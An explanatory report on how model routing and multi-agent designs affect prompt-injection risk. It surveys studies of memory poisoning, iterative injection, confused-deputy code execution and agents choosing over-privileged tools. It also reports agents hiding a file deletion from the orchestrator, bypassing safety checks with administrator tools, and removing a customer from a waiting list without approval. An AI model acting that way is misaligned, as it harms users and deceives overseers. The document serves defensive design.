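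Hostile text can also outlast the request that brought it in. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. One attack in the survey, MINJA, placed false entries in an agent's memory with a success rate of 98.2%, using only queries. If the factory's agent saves notes from a hostile web page, it may read them again during a later request that the router handles correctly. The product above covers only a single request, so it excludes this harm.

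### A model that resists injection less well

A model router's choice of language model affects how well the system resists prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, organized a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. In one scenario, the harmful action was to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary, so a planner that reads only the summary would not detect the attack.

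The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound, because participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker might do better. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as participants made more attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 140 for a 50% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

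Other tests have produced much higher success rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents that handle legal work, such as redirecting confidential emails to the wrong recipient. *IterInject* (2026) repeatedly refined its attack texts based on how the agent responded. On one benchmark, this raised the success rate from almost zero to between 33% and 90%, depending on the model.

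| Test | Least vulnerable model | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |
| Legal work | Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% | GPT-5.2, 66.2% |
| Refined attack texts | GLM, 33.1% | DeepSeek, 90.3% |

The rows used different tasks and attacks, so the models can't be reliably compared across rows. Within each row, the choice of model made a large difference. It also mattered more than the agent framework in the legal tests, where GPT-5.2's rate was 66.2% in one framework and 65.0% in another. In *IterInject*, the four models ranked in a similar order on a second benchmark. All the models in the table are older than GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so a company that uses newer models would have to test them itself.

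Sending a request to a stronger model doesn't necessarily make it safer, because a model's price and general ability are poor guides to its resistance to prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. In the legal tests, the open model OSS-120B had an attack success rate of 30.9%, less than half of GPT-5.2's. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes the lower rate to OSS-120B's limited context, which caused it to miss some of the hostile text.

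The rates from the competition can illustrate the effect of a wrong route. Suppose the factory's usual model for suppliers' emails obeys hostile text 0.5% of the time, and the router sends 2% of the emails to a model that obeys it 8.5% of the time. The average is then

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 8.5% = 0.66%.

Accidental misrouting raises the risk from a hostile email by about a third. An attacker who can force the weaker route raises it to 8.5%, 17 times the usual rate.

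### Harmful requests sent to weaker models

Ordinary routing errors would matter more if routers tended to send dangerous text to the weaker model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* tested this in 2025 by giving 50 harmful requests to three open routers and two commercial ones. The open routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, and the commercial routers chose between a larger and a smaller model from the same company.

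| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 8% |
| LLM scorer | 48% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69% |

Four of the five routers sent most of the requests to the weaker model, although the LLM scorer did about the same as a random choice. Mistral 7B complied with all the harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with none of the plain-language requests, but with 60% of those the attacker had rewritten to be persuasive. With the matrix factorization router, about 96% of the plain-language requests would therefore have received a harmful answer, compared with none if GPT-4o had handled them all.

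The study also found that 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weaker model closely resembled examples in the open routers' training data. The researchers suggest that this could indicate a backdoor, but similarity doesn't show that anyone planted the examples. A simpler explanation may be that Chatbot Arena voters preferred an answer over a refusal, which would have taught the routers that the weaker model did well on such requests.

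These results are old, and today's cheap models may refuse more often than Mistral 7B did. The study also tested harmful requests from users, not hostile text in documents. An injected instruction may call for an ordinary-looking action, such as forwarding an email, so a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still follow it. Routers also don't necessarily send injected text to weaker models, since Shafran and colleagues found that unusual text often moved queries to the strong model.

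### A tool with more privilege than the task needs

Tools that can complete the same task may differ in what else they can do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose the tool with fewer privileges. A choice is over-privileged if a tool with lower privileges would also be sufficient and the agent hasn't tried it yet.

The researchers created 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone. The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call worked. The broad tools worked on the first call. An agent had five turns, so it could repeat a call or try another narrow tool.

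Six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In one scenario, an agent using Qwen3-4B, another small model, had to enroll a student in a biology course. When the first tool was briefly unavailable, the agent switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks, although it had not tried two other narrow tools.

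Temporary errors caused most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices. It picked a broad tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Without the errors, its rate might have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%. Yang and colleagues made errors unavoidable, so their percentages overstate how often these models would choose too much privilege when tools work normally. The percentages may be closer to what a company would see during an outage.

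Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not stop it from choosing over-privileged tools. After such training, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B on a separate safety test rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. The requests in the tool-choice scenarios were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them. Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

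Training models specifically to limit privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues first gave models examples of careful tool choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks without broad tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test, including the error on the first call, so the improvement may be smaller in other settings.

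This study shows that agents sometimes choose more privilege than they need. It didn't test injected hostile text, so the idea that an attacker could exploit that choice is an inference. In the factory, suppose the stock query times out and the agent checks the warehouse through the order tool. The planner still gets the correct number of fans. But if the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to order 5,000 more, the agent now has a tool that can place that order.

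### Why a narrow route can protect

A router can also make an injection less dangerous by not giving the agent access to the harmful action. Rai tested this in a small pilot in which the Qwen agent worked on six tasks while hostile text appeared in its tool results.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks in 108 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MCP, all tools exposed | 16 | 14.8% |
| Code mode without a router | 10 | 9.3% |
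| Code mode with a router, about 2.4 tools exposed | 0 | 0% |

The fall from 14.8% to 0% can't all be attributed to the router, because the last arrangement also used code mode. The difference between plain MCP and code mode could be due to chance. Rai attributes the 0% result mainly to the short list of tools, since the agent usually couldn't call the tool the attacker needed.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. The simulated company had 42 tools, and the router's list contained 2.4 on average. If the attacker's tool was no more likely than any other to be listed, it appeared in about 6% of runs. Multiplying 14.8% by 6% gives a success rate of about 0.9%, or about one expected success in 108 runs, so zero successes would be quite likely by chance. The model may have been just as likely as before to follow the injected instruction when the tool was available, but P(harmful action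 available) had fallen from 1 to about 0.06.

The pilot used only six tasks and one agent, too few to establish that the true rate is zero. Only one style of hostile text succeeded in any arrangement, and Rai wrote all the attacks.

A short tool list helps only if the attacker needs a tool that the task doesn't. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the harmful action was always related to the agent's task. When the factory's planner asks for a production order, the order tool has to be on the list, and an injection can change 1,135 kettles to 1,535 without any other tool.

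Errors can also lengthen the list of tools available to the agent. Rai's bounded fallback let the agent search the full catalogue after a miss. This is useful for ordinary tasks, but if hostile text made the first attempt fail, the agent might gain access to the tool the attacker wanted. Rai didn't test such an attack.

Most importantly, the protection depends on the router being trustworthy. Rai's test with a malicious tool showed that an attacker may be able to get a harmful tool onto the short list. Rai therefore concludes that a router's selection should never count as permission to use a tool, and that permission requires a separate check.

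### A sub-agent without the usual checks

In a system with several agents, an orchestrator often acts as the router by dividing a task and assigning the parts to sub-agents. It also reads their reports, so if a sub-agent has read hostile text, its report may influence where the orchestrator sends the next step.

Paul and Nandy measured this in a financial system where a compliance agent checked results against regulations and a code agent ran calculations without such safeguards. Injected text caused the orchestrator to send work to an unsuitable agent, such as compliance work to the code agent, in 32% of attempts. This is again the highest rate among three older models, and with 50 attempts, sampling uncertainty gives a range of about 21% to 46%. By changing the route, the attack also removed a check, so P(wrong route) and P(harmful action available) would both rise in the product.

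*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. A user asked for the contents of a web page, and the page returned text that looked like an error report. The system used the report to decide what to do next and handed the job to an agent that could run code. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted component to misuse its authority.

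Across five ways of organizing the agents, the attack ran malicious code in an average of 45% to 64% of attempts. Injections from earlier research, which told the agent what to do, worked in 0% to 1%. A model's resistance to ordinary injection may therefore be a poor guide to its resistance to a false report from another agent. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions, and newer models may do better.

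Misrouting by an orchestrator can't explain all of these results. In one of the five arrangements, the agents took turns in a fixed order, so no orchestrator chose among them, yet the attack still succeeded in a reported 58% of attempts. (The true average must be at least 60%, because the paper's rates for the four individual models range from 60% to 100%.) The code-running agent still took its turn, and hostile text reached it because every agent could see part of the others' work.

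A stronger orchestrator didn't help either. In one framework, Triedman and colleagues tested an attack that collected personal data and sent it out. When the attack came from a local file, it succeeded in 37% or 65% of attempts with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, depending on the sub-agents' model, and in 23% or 42% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They suggest that better orchestrators complete long sequences of steps more reliably, including an attacker's.

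Sometimes a check worked in one agent but the system still failed. In several runs, the coding agent recognized that the code was malicious and added warnings, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code executed. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code, so the agent that reads files wrote some instead and labelled it as dangerous, and a third agent ran it. The factory could have the same problem if the purchasing agent refused a suspicious order and the orchestrator then passed it to the reporting agent.

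An injection can also spread when the orchestrator makes no mistake. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system whose orchestrator, database agent and notification agent each used CaMeL, a defense that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads outside text. The notification agent was supposed to send one colleague a summary about a job applicant. Hostile text didn't change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent, but the notification agent's plan gained a step that emailed data to someone else. This probably happened because one agent's output became part of the next agent's request, so the notification agent had already received the hostile text when it made its plan. The example shows that protecting each agent separately may not be enough, but not how often such an attack succeeds.

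Asking a second agent to check the first can fail for a similar reason. In a case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for a summary of a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent deleted the file and returned the summary. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the result, opened the same page and followed the same instruction. The orchestrator kept both sub-agents in charge, and its final answer gave a good summary without mentioning the deletion. The checker would have been safer if it had compared the summary with a copy of the page with the instructions already removed, or if it had been unable to delete files.

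Chu argues more generally that a control at one layer of an agentic system can't detect an attack confined to another. The argument depends on how strictly the layers are separated, and in practice a single control may cover several. But it applies to a filter that inspects only incoming emails. In the factory, when the email reader sends a message with a supplier's delivery dates to the purchasing agent, such a filter wouldn't inspect that message or anything hidden among the dates.

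## How can routing errors be found and their harm limited?

The factory can find some routing errors by testing the router before use and others by monitoring it afterwards. Some errors will get past both, and no filter catches every hostile email, so the factory also needs to limit what a wrong route can do.

### Tests that count the cost of each error

An accuracy score counts all errors equally, although some do far more harm than others. A table can show the difference, with a row for each route that would have suited a request and a column for each route the router could choose. Each cell gives how much worse the chosen route is than the suitable one.

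| Right route | Chose steady-sales | Chose seasonal | Chose promotions | Asked the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-sales model | $0 | $200 | $2,816 | $10 |
| Seasonal model | $900 | $0 | $1,500 | $10 |
| Promotions model | $5,760 | $5,000 | $0 | $10 |
| None of the three | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

*The $2,816 is the unrounded extra cost of the wrong demand model in the kettle example. The $5,760 comes from the same example, for a forecast 400 kettles too low, and assumes the usual margin. The other amounts are invented.*

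If n(i, j) is the number of tests in which route i was right and the router chose j, and C(i, j) is the cost in that cell, the total cost of a router's errors is

total cost = Σ n(i, j) × C(i, j).

Suppose two routers handle the same 1,000 forecasts for products that sell steadily. Router A makes 30 errors and picks the promotions model each time, which costs 30 × $2,816 = $84,480. Router B makes 50 errors, picking the promotions model in 5 and the seasonal model in 45, which costs 5 × $2,816 + 45 × $200 = $23,080. Router B is less accurate (95% versus 97%), but its errors cost just over a quarter as much.

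Router B's total cost depends heavily on five expensive errors, and another test might produce more of them. But router B would need 27 expensive errors, along with its 45 cheap ones, to cost as much as router A.

To build such a table, the factory has to know which route was right. It can run all three demand models on past seasons and compare their forecasts with what customers bought. A poor model sometimes comes closest by luck, so the factory should compare average costs over many similar products. This takes planners' time, and it can't cover kinds of product the factory has never sold.

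### What the tests should include

Ordinary requests alone make the test too easy. The factory should add three kinds of case:

- requests that no tool fits, such as a forecast for a product without a sales history, where the router should ask the planner;
- the same request in different words, such as "clearance weekend" instead of "discount";
- catalogues with a hostile description, such as a promotions model that claims to suit every product.

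It should report each kind separately, because a combined score depends on how many cases of each kind the test happens to contain.

Some results can't be scored, for example because the agent's answer is garbled. Counting these as passes makes a router look safer than it is. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn that this mistake distorts attack tests most on the most evasive and severe responses. If 4 of 100 attacks succeed, 90 fail and 6 can't be scored, the success rate is between 4% and 10%.

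A router that makes no errors in 300 independent tests may still be wrong about 1% of the time. If its true error rate is 1%, the chance of that result is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, when a router makes no errors in n tests, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 / n. At $2,816 per error, a 1% error rate would cost $28,160 over 1,000 forecasts. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the factory would need about 3,000 tests without an error.

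The tests also have to be independent. Ten wordings of each of 30 requests make 300 tests, but if the router treats all ten wordings alike, they count as only 30, and the limit rises to about 10%. For hostile descriptions, the limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will look for others.

### An evaluation of small decision models

In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) tested two of the small models that return a decision directly: LAYA, which anyone can download, and JEV, a hosted service. The test covered 11 kinds of decision that an agent's software makes, using 7,283 cases from 18 public sources and 6,640 variants of those cases. Both models received the same text for every case, so differences between their answers came from the models, not the prompts. Li did not train either model further for these tasks. But all the sources are public and JEV's training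 data is not, so some of JEV's high scores may partly reflect cases it had already seen.

| Test | LAYA | JEV |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool from 50, the others picked at random | 53.8% | At least 98.8% |
| Chose the right tool when the others were similar but unsuitable | 61.6% | 98.9% |
| Called for a tool when the request needed none | 74.7% | 40.0% |
| Changed its decision when the options were in reverse order | 30.3% | 1.8% |
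| Detected an injection inside a longer document | 48–51% | 91–93% |

JEV was more accurate on nine of the eleven kinds of decision, but neither model beat chance at choosing between a cheap and a strong language model. Li used 200 requests that both language models had answered correctly and 200 that only the strong one had. JEV chose the cheap model for 99.5% of the requests, so it was right half the time. LAYA chose the cheap model for 58.5% of requests when the options were in their original order and 82.3% when the order was reversed. The labels were imperfect because most requests were multiple-choice questions, and the cheap model could have guessed some answers. The result also can't be extended to routers trained for this job.

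The tests with similar tools counted some good choices as errors, a problem that could also affect the factory's own tests. JEV's score first fell to 84.5%, but a language model that reviewed the cases found a second suitable tool in about a fifth of them. The 98.9% in the table covers only cases with one suitable tool.

LAYA has trouble with long lists because all the options share a limit of 192 tokens, so with 50 tools each description is cut to about four tokens. A test with five tools would not have revealed this, so the factory should test a router with its full catalogue.

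A single test with one set of instructions can't reliably show which of two routers is more accurate if their scores are only three percentage points apart. When Li reworded the instructions and drew new samples of cases, accuracy on each kind of decision varied by 5 to 15 points.

Li also found errors in the first version of the study, including one in how it tested thresholds meant to keep the miss rate below 5%. Li had chosen the thresholds and measured the miss rate on the same cases, so the thresholds met the target automatically. With thresholds chosen on one half of the cases and tested on the other, the miss rate exceeded 5% in about half of the trials. For decisions with only 100 to 200 relevant cases, it was 10% to 17% in the worst trials.

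In another error, Li left out the cost of a small model that screened requests before a language model reviewed them. The screening had appeared to save 23.9%, but with that cost included it saved 4.3%. A more cautious threshold made the combination 4.7% more expensive than the language model alone. The factory should likewise include the cost of the router, every check and the planners' time when it calculates what routing saves.

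### Records of every route

Once the router is in use, the factory should log the request, the catalogue version, the options and their scores, the chosen route, the parameters and the result for each choice. For a forecast, it should later add the actual sales. An investigator could then tell whether a surplus began with the wrong demand model, the wrong product number or a poor calculation.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends logging tool use in a form that people can read and denying agents write access to the logs. It also warns that the logs of agentic systems become very large and that much of their content is repetitive. Logs can also contain suppliers' prices, so the factory has another set of confidential data to protect.

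A log may also look normal during an attack. In a scenario from the same guidance, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log shows only actions by a trusted agent, so the attack takes longer to detect.

The factory can watch for changes in each route's share of requests. Suppose the promotions model normally makes 10% of the factory's 200 forecasts a week. The expected weekly count is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. An alarm set at 33 forecasts a week would go off by chance less than once in five years but would detect a router that suddenly sent 20% of requests to this model.

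This alarm would also go off before a real holiday campaign, so someone has to investigate each alert. It would miss a single manipulated order, and it would never detect a router that had always chosen badly, because that router's shares wouldn't change.

A shift can come from new requests or from a change in the router. To tell them apart, the factory can send the router the same test requests every day. When Li repeated 1,080 cases a day later, JEV changed five decisions, although the service reported the same version number. So few changes would be harmless in most uses, but a sudden increase would suggest that the supplier had altered the model.

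### A simple baseline for each forecast

The factory can compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as sales in the same month of earlier years. The check flags a forecast when

|forecast − baseline| / baseline > 25%.

For seasonal products, the same month of the previous year is a better baseline than the previous month. A correct September forecast for fans is well below August's sales, so a comparison with August would flag it every year.

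How well the check works depends on how steady the baseline is. Suppose kettle sales average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, as in the newsvendor example, and haven't risen or fallen over the years.

| Baseline | Flags a correct forecast of 1,000 | Flags a wrong forecast of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's sales | 21% of the time | 73% of the time |
| Average of the last three years | 4% of the time | 85% of the time |

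The longer average gives fewer false alarms and catches more errors, but it adapts slowly if a product's sales really are growing. New products have no baseline. The check can also fail if the forecast and the baseline come from the same faulty record, such as one with duplicate orders.

An error below the threshold passes, but its cost is limited. With a baseline of exactly 1,000, the highest forecast that passes is 1,250. The factory would then make about 1,385 kettles, and the expected extra cost would be $1,390, about half of the $2,816.

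### Order caps and human approval

An order cap is a rule in the order tool that rejects any quantity above a limit. The rule has to be in the software that executes the order, because a language model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Noumi and colleagues argue the same about spending limits in general, because a prompt doesn't filter what the system executes and hostile text may cause the model to disregard the prompt.

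A cap also blocks legitimate orders when demand rises. The table shows the effect of a 1,300-kettle cap when the forecast is 1,400 and the newsvendor rule therefore calls for 1,535.

| Real average demand | Extra cost without a cap | Extra cost with a cap of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the forecast is wrong) | $2,816 | $690 |
| 1,400 (the forecast is right) | $0 | $2,040 |

The cap saves about $2,130 when the forecast is wrong and costs $2,040 when the forecast is right, so a strict cap saves money overall only if at least about half of such high forecasts are wrong. Letting the cap trigger a review usually makes more sense. If a planner who can approve the order spends $10 worth of time on it, the factory avoids most of the loss in both cases.

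The cap should apply to the season's total, or an agent could place two orders of 800. This cap also limits the damage from duplicate orders, but giving each order a unique number prevents them more directly, because the order tool can ignore a number it has already processed. IBM reports in its advice to agent developers that early agents caused double charges by retrying payments that seemed to have failed.

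The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could write text meant to make it treat an order as routine.

Too many reviews can tire or overload reviewers, who may then approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. If the factory places 200 orders a week, reviewing all of them costs $2,000 in planners' time. Reviewing only those above the limit, say 10, costs $100 and leaves more time for each. But an attacker who learns the limit can avoid review by keeping orders just below it.

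An attack can also bypass human review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that must ask before it downloads software. If hijacked, the agent could instead add a reference to a malicious package to the code, and the user might install the package when the code fails to run. In the factory, a hostile email could cause the agent to justify a large order by citing a discount that doesn't exist. The planner should therefore see the demand model's name, the baseline and the marketing calendar entry directly from the company's records, not from the agent's summary.

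A second agent could check orders of moderate size, as the Australian guidance suggests, with a person also checking the riskiest ones. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20% of bad orders, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same orders, the second agent adds cost without catching any more.

### Fallbacks that don't weaken protection

A fallback should have a limit on attempts, as Rai's small test suggested, and the next step should depend on the type of failure. For example, IBM advises developers to have the agent correct invalid parameters but pass refused requests to a person.

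The fallback route should also be at least as safe as the original. Let S(m) be the safeguards on route m, such as human approval. With D(m) and P(m) again standing for a route's data and privileges, route m′ may replace m only if

- D(m′) ⊆ D(m), so it receives no additional data;
- P(m′) ⊆ P(m), so it can't do anything more;
- S(m) ⊆ S(m′), so it keeps every safeguard.

If the stock query fails, the system can use a read-only copy of this morning's stock list, which meets all three conditions. The order tool also shows stock levels, but it fails the second condition because it can place orders. For suppliers' emails, resistance to prompt injection should count as a safeguard, so the system shouldn't replace an overloaded language model with one that follows injected instructions more often.

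The software has to enforce these conditions, since an agent may not keep to them. Yang and colleagues found that, in most of the models they tested, unnecessary privilege usually meant an administrator's authority or a way around safety checks. For the large open model Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42% in scenarios that offered extra authority, 46% in those that offered a way around checks, and 13% in those where the broad tools affected more users or systems than necessary.

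The rule sometimes stops work that a less strict system would finish. If the stock query is down and there is no recent copy of the stock list, the factory places no order until someone checks the warehouse. A copy can also be out of date. If 300 kettles arrived at noon, the morning's copy omits them and the factory may make 300 too many.

### Permissions decided outside the router

As Rai concluded, a router's selection should not count as permission to use a tool. A separate piece of software should check every call before it runs, based on who made the request and where the data came from:

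allowed actions = the user's rights ∩ the task's needs ∩ what the least trusted data permits.

Here ∩ means that an action has to be on all three lists. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and less wherever possible. The factory could use rules like these:

| User | Least trusted text the agent has read | Use of the order tool |
|---|---|---|
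| Planner | The company's sales records | Up to 1,300 units without approval |
| Planner | A supplier's email | Can propose an order, but the planner has to confirm it |
| Warehouse worker | Any | None |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking authorization centrally for each request. If the system checks only when it starts, an attacker can use a permission that should no longer apply. The centre's guidance describes a customer service agent that kept relying on old authorization decisions after an attacker had taken over its scheduling component. The attacker could then reach account functions, and then the agents that handled billing and refunds.

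Checking every call adds some delay, and someone has to keep the lists of rights current. The rules can also become inconvenient. Under the second row of the table, nearly every order would need approval, because nearly every production plan depends on suppliers' emails. Permission checks also don't prevent unwise orders that are within an agent's rights. A planner's agent may be authorized to order 1,200 kettles when customers want 700.

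### Designs that limit what hostile text can influence

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The designs restrict what the language model can do if it is fooled, so they don't depend on it recognizing an attack.

The simplest design is a fixed list of actions. The language model only translates a request into one of these actions, such as "forecast fans with the seasonal model" or "show the stock of motors". It never receives the results, so hostile text in them can't affect its next choice. But the agent can't use one result to decide what to do next, so it can't check a delivery date and then adjust the order accordingly.

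A more flexible agent can read results, but only after it has settled on a plan. For September's fans, it might plan to run the seasonal model, read the motor delivery dates and propose an order. A supplier's email can't add a step or switch to the promotions model, because the agent chose the steps and the model before opening the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which software also checks the plan against security rules before any step runs.

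Hostile text can still change the data that passes through a fixed plan. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Similarly, an email to the factory could claim that 5,000 motors are on the way when only 500 are.

A fixed plan also prevents useful changes. If the supplier writes that it has canceled the delivery, the agent can't add a search for another supplier. It has to stop and make a new plan, and it loses the protection if the email is still in its context when it writes that plan. A fixed plan doesn't correct mistakes that no attacker caused, either. If the agent wrongly chose the promotions model at the start, it keeps that choice to the end.

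Other designs let one language model use tools and give untrusted text, such as an email, to a separate, quarantined model that has none. The quarantined model can return its answer in a strict format, such as a date and a number, which leaves little room for an instruction. Alternatively, ordinary software can store the answer under a label, which the model with tools can pass to a tool without reading the answer itself.

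One form of this separation uses a different quarantined model for each document, so that a hostile email can't affect how the agent reads the other documents. In another, the main model writes a complete program that specifies every tool call and every use of a quarantined model. CaMeL, the defense from the earlier multi-agent example, works this way.

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection in a design with two models can't add a tool call, but it can cause a wrong answer that the plan then uses. Confidential data can also leak. CaMeL tags data so that a monitor can block calls that would send confidential information to the wrong place, but the same paper shows that information can still leak if the tags follow the data and not the decisions based on it. For example, the factory's plan might send a supplier one message if the factory's secret price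 limit is above $12 and another if it is below. Neither message contains the limit, but the supplier learns something about it from which message arrives.

Strict formats also leave out anything that has no field. If the form has fields only for a date and a quantity, the agent won't receive the news that the supplier has changed the motor's voltage. The extra model calls add cost and delay.

The sixth design protects against hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request from the context before the model writes its answer. This removes the attempt to get a discount, but also any details that the answer could have addressed.

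Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several designs and building agents for specific jobs. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They use ten case studies to support their proposals and explain the trade-offs, but the factory can't work out from these how many useful tasks it would lose.

### Official guidance

In December 2025, OWASP, which publishes free security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, including hijacked agent behavior, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privilege (OWASP, 2025). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires. This goes further than limiting privilege. For example, capping an agent's orders at 1,300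 kettles limits its privilege, while requiring a planner to confirm each order also limits its autonomy.

Government guidance is stricter about which tasks to automate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in four other countries advise organizations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the factory's agent could prepare forecasts, but a person would probably have to place the orders, so the factory would save less time than hoped.

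The centre's parent agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), repeated the advice in July, asking organizations to start with lower-risk uses and to monitor agents' decisions and tool use continuously. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an agent completing a booking task had removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not reverse the change. A production order can be just as hard to undo once the factory has cut the material.

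These documents recommend practices but don't measure how much each one reduces the risk, so the factory has to set its own priorities. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a method for setting them, developed at Singapore's government technology agency. An organization lists each risk with its source, the way the system could fail and the harm that could follow, then assigns controls to it.

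Three kinds of failure could each cause overproduction in the factory. The agent may make a mistake by itself, such as picking the promotions model when it shouldn't. An outsider may manipulate the agent by emailing it about a false campaign. Or a tool may malfunction, for example if the order tool's confirmation never arrives and the agent orders again. Baseline checks help with the first two, but only the order tool's own records can reliably prevent the duplicate order.

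Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after an organization applies several controls, and the factory should record that risk too. For its order tool, the record would include orders that exceed real demand but are small enough to pass without review.
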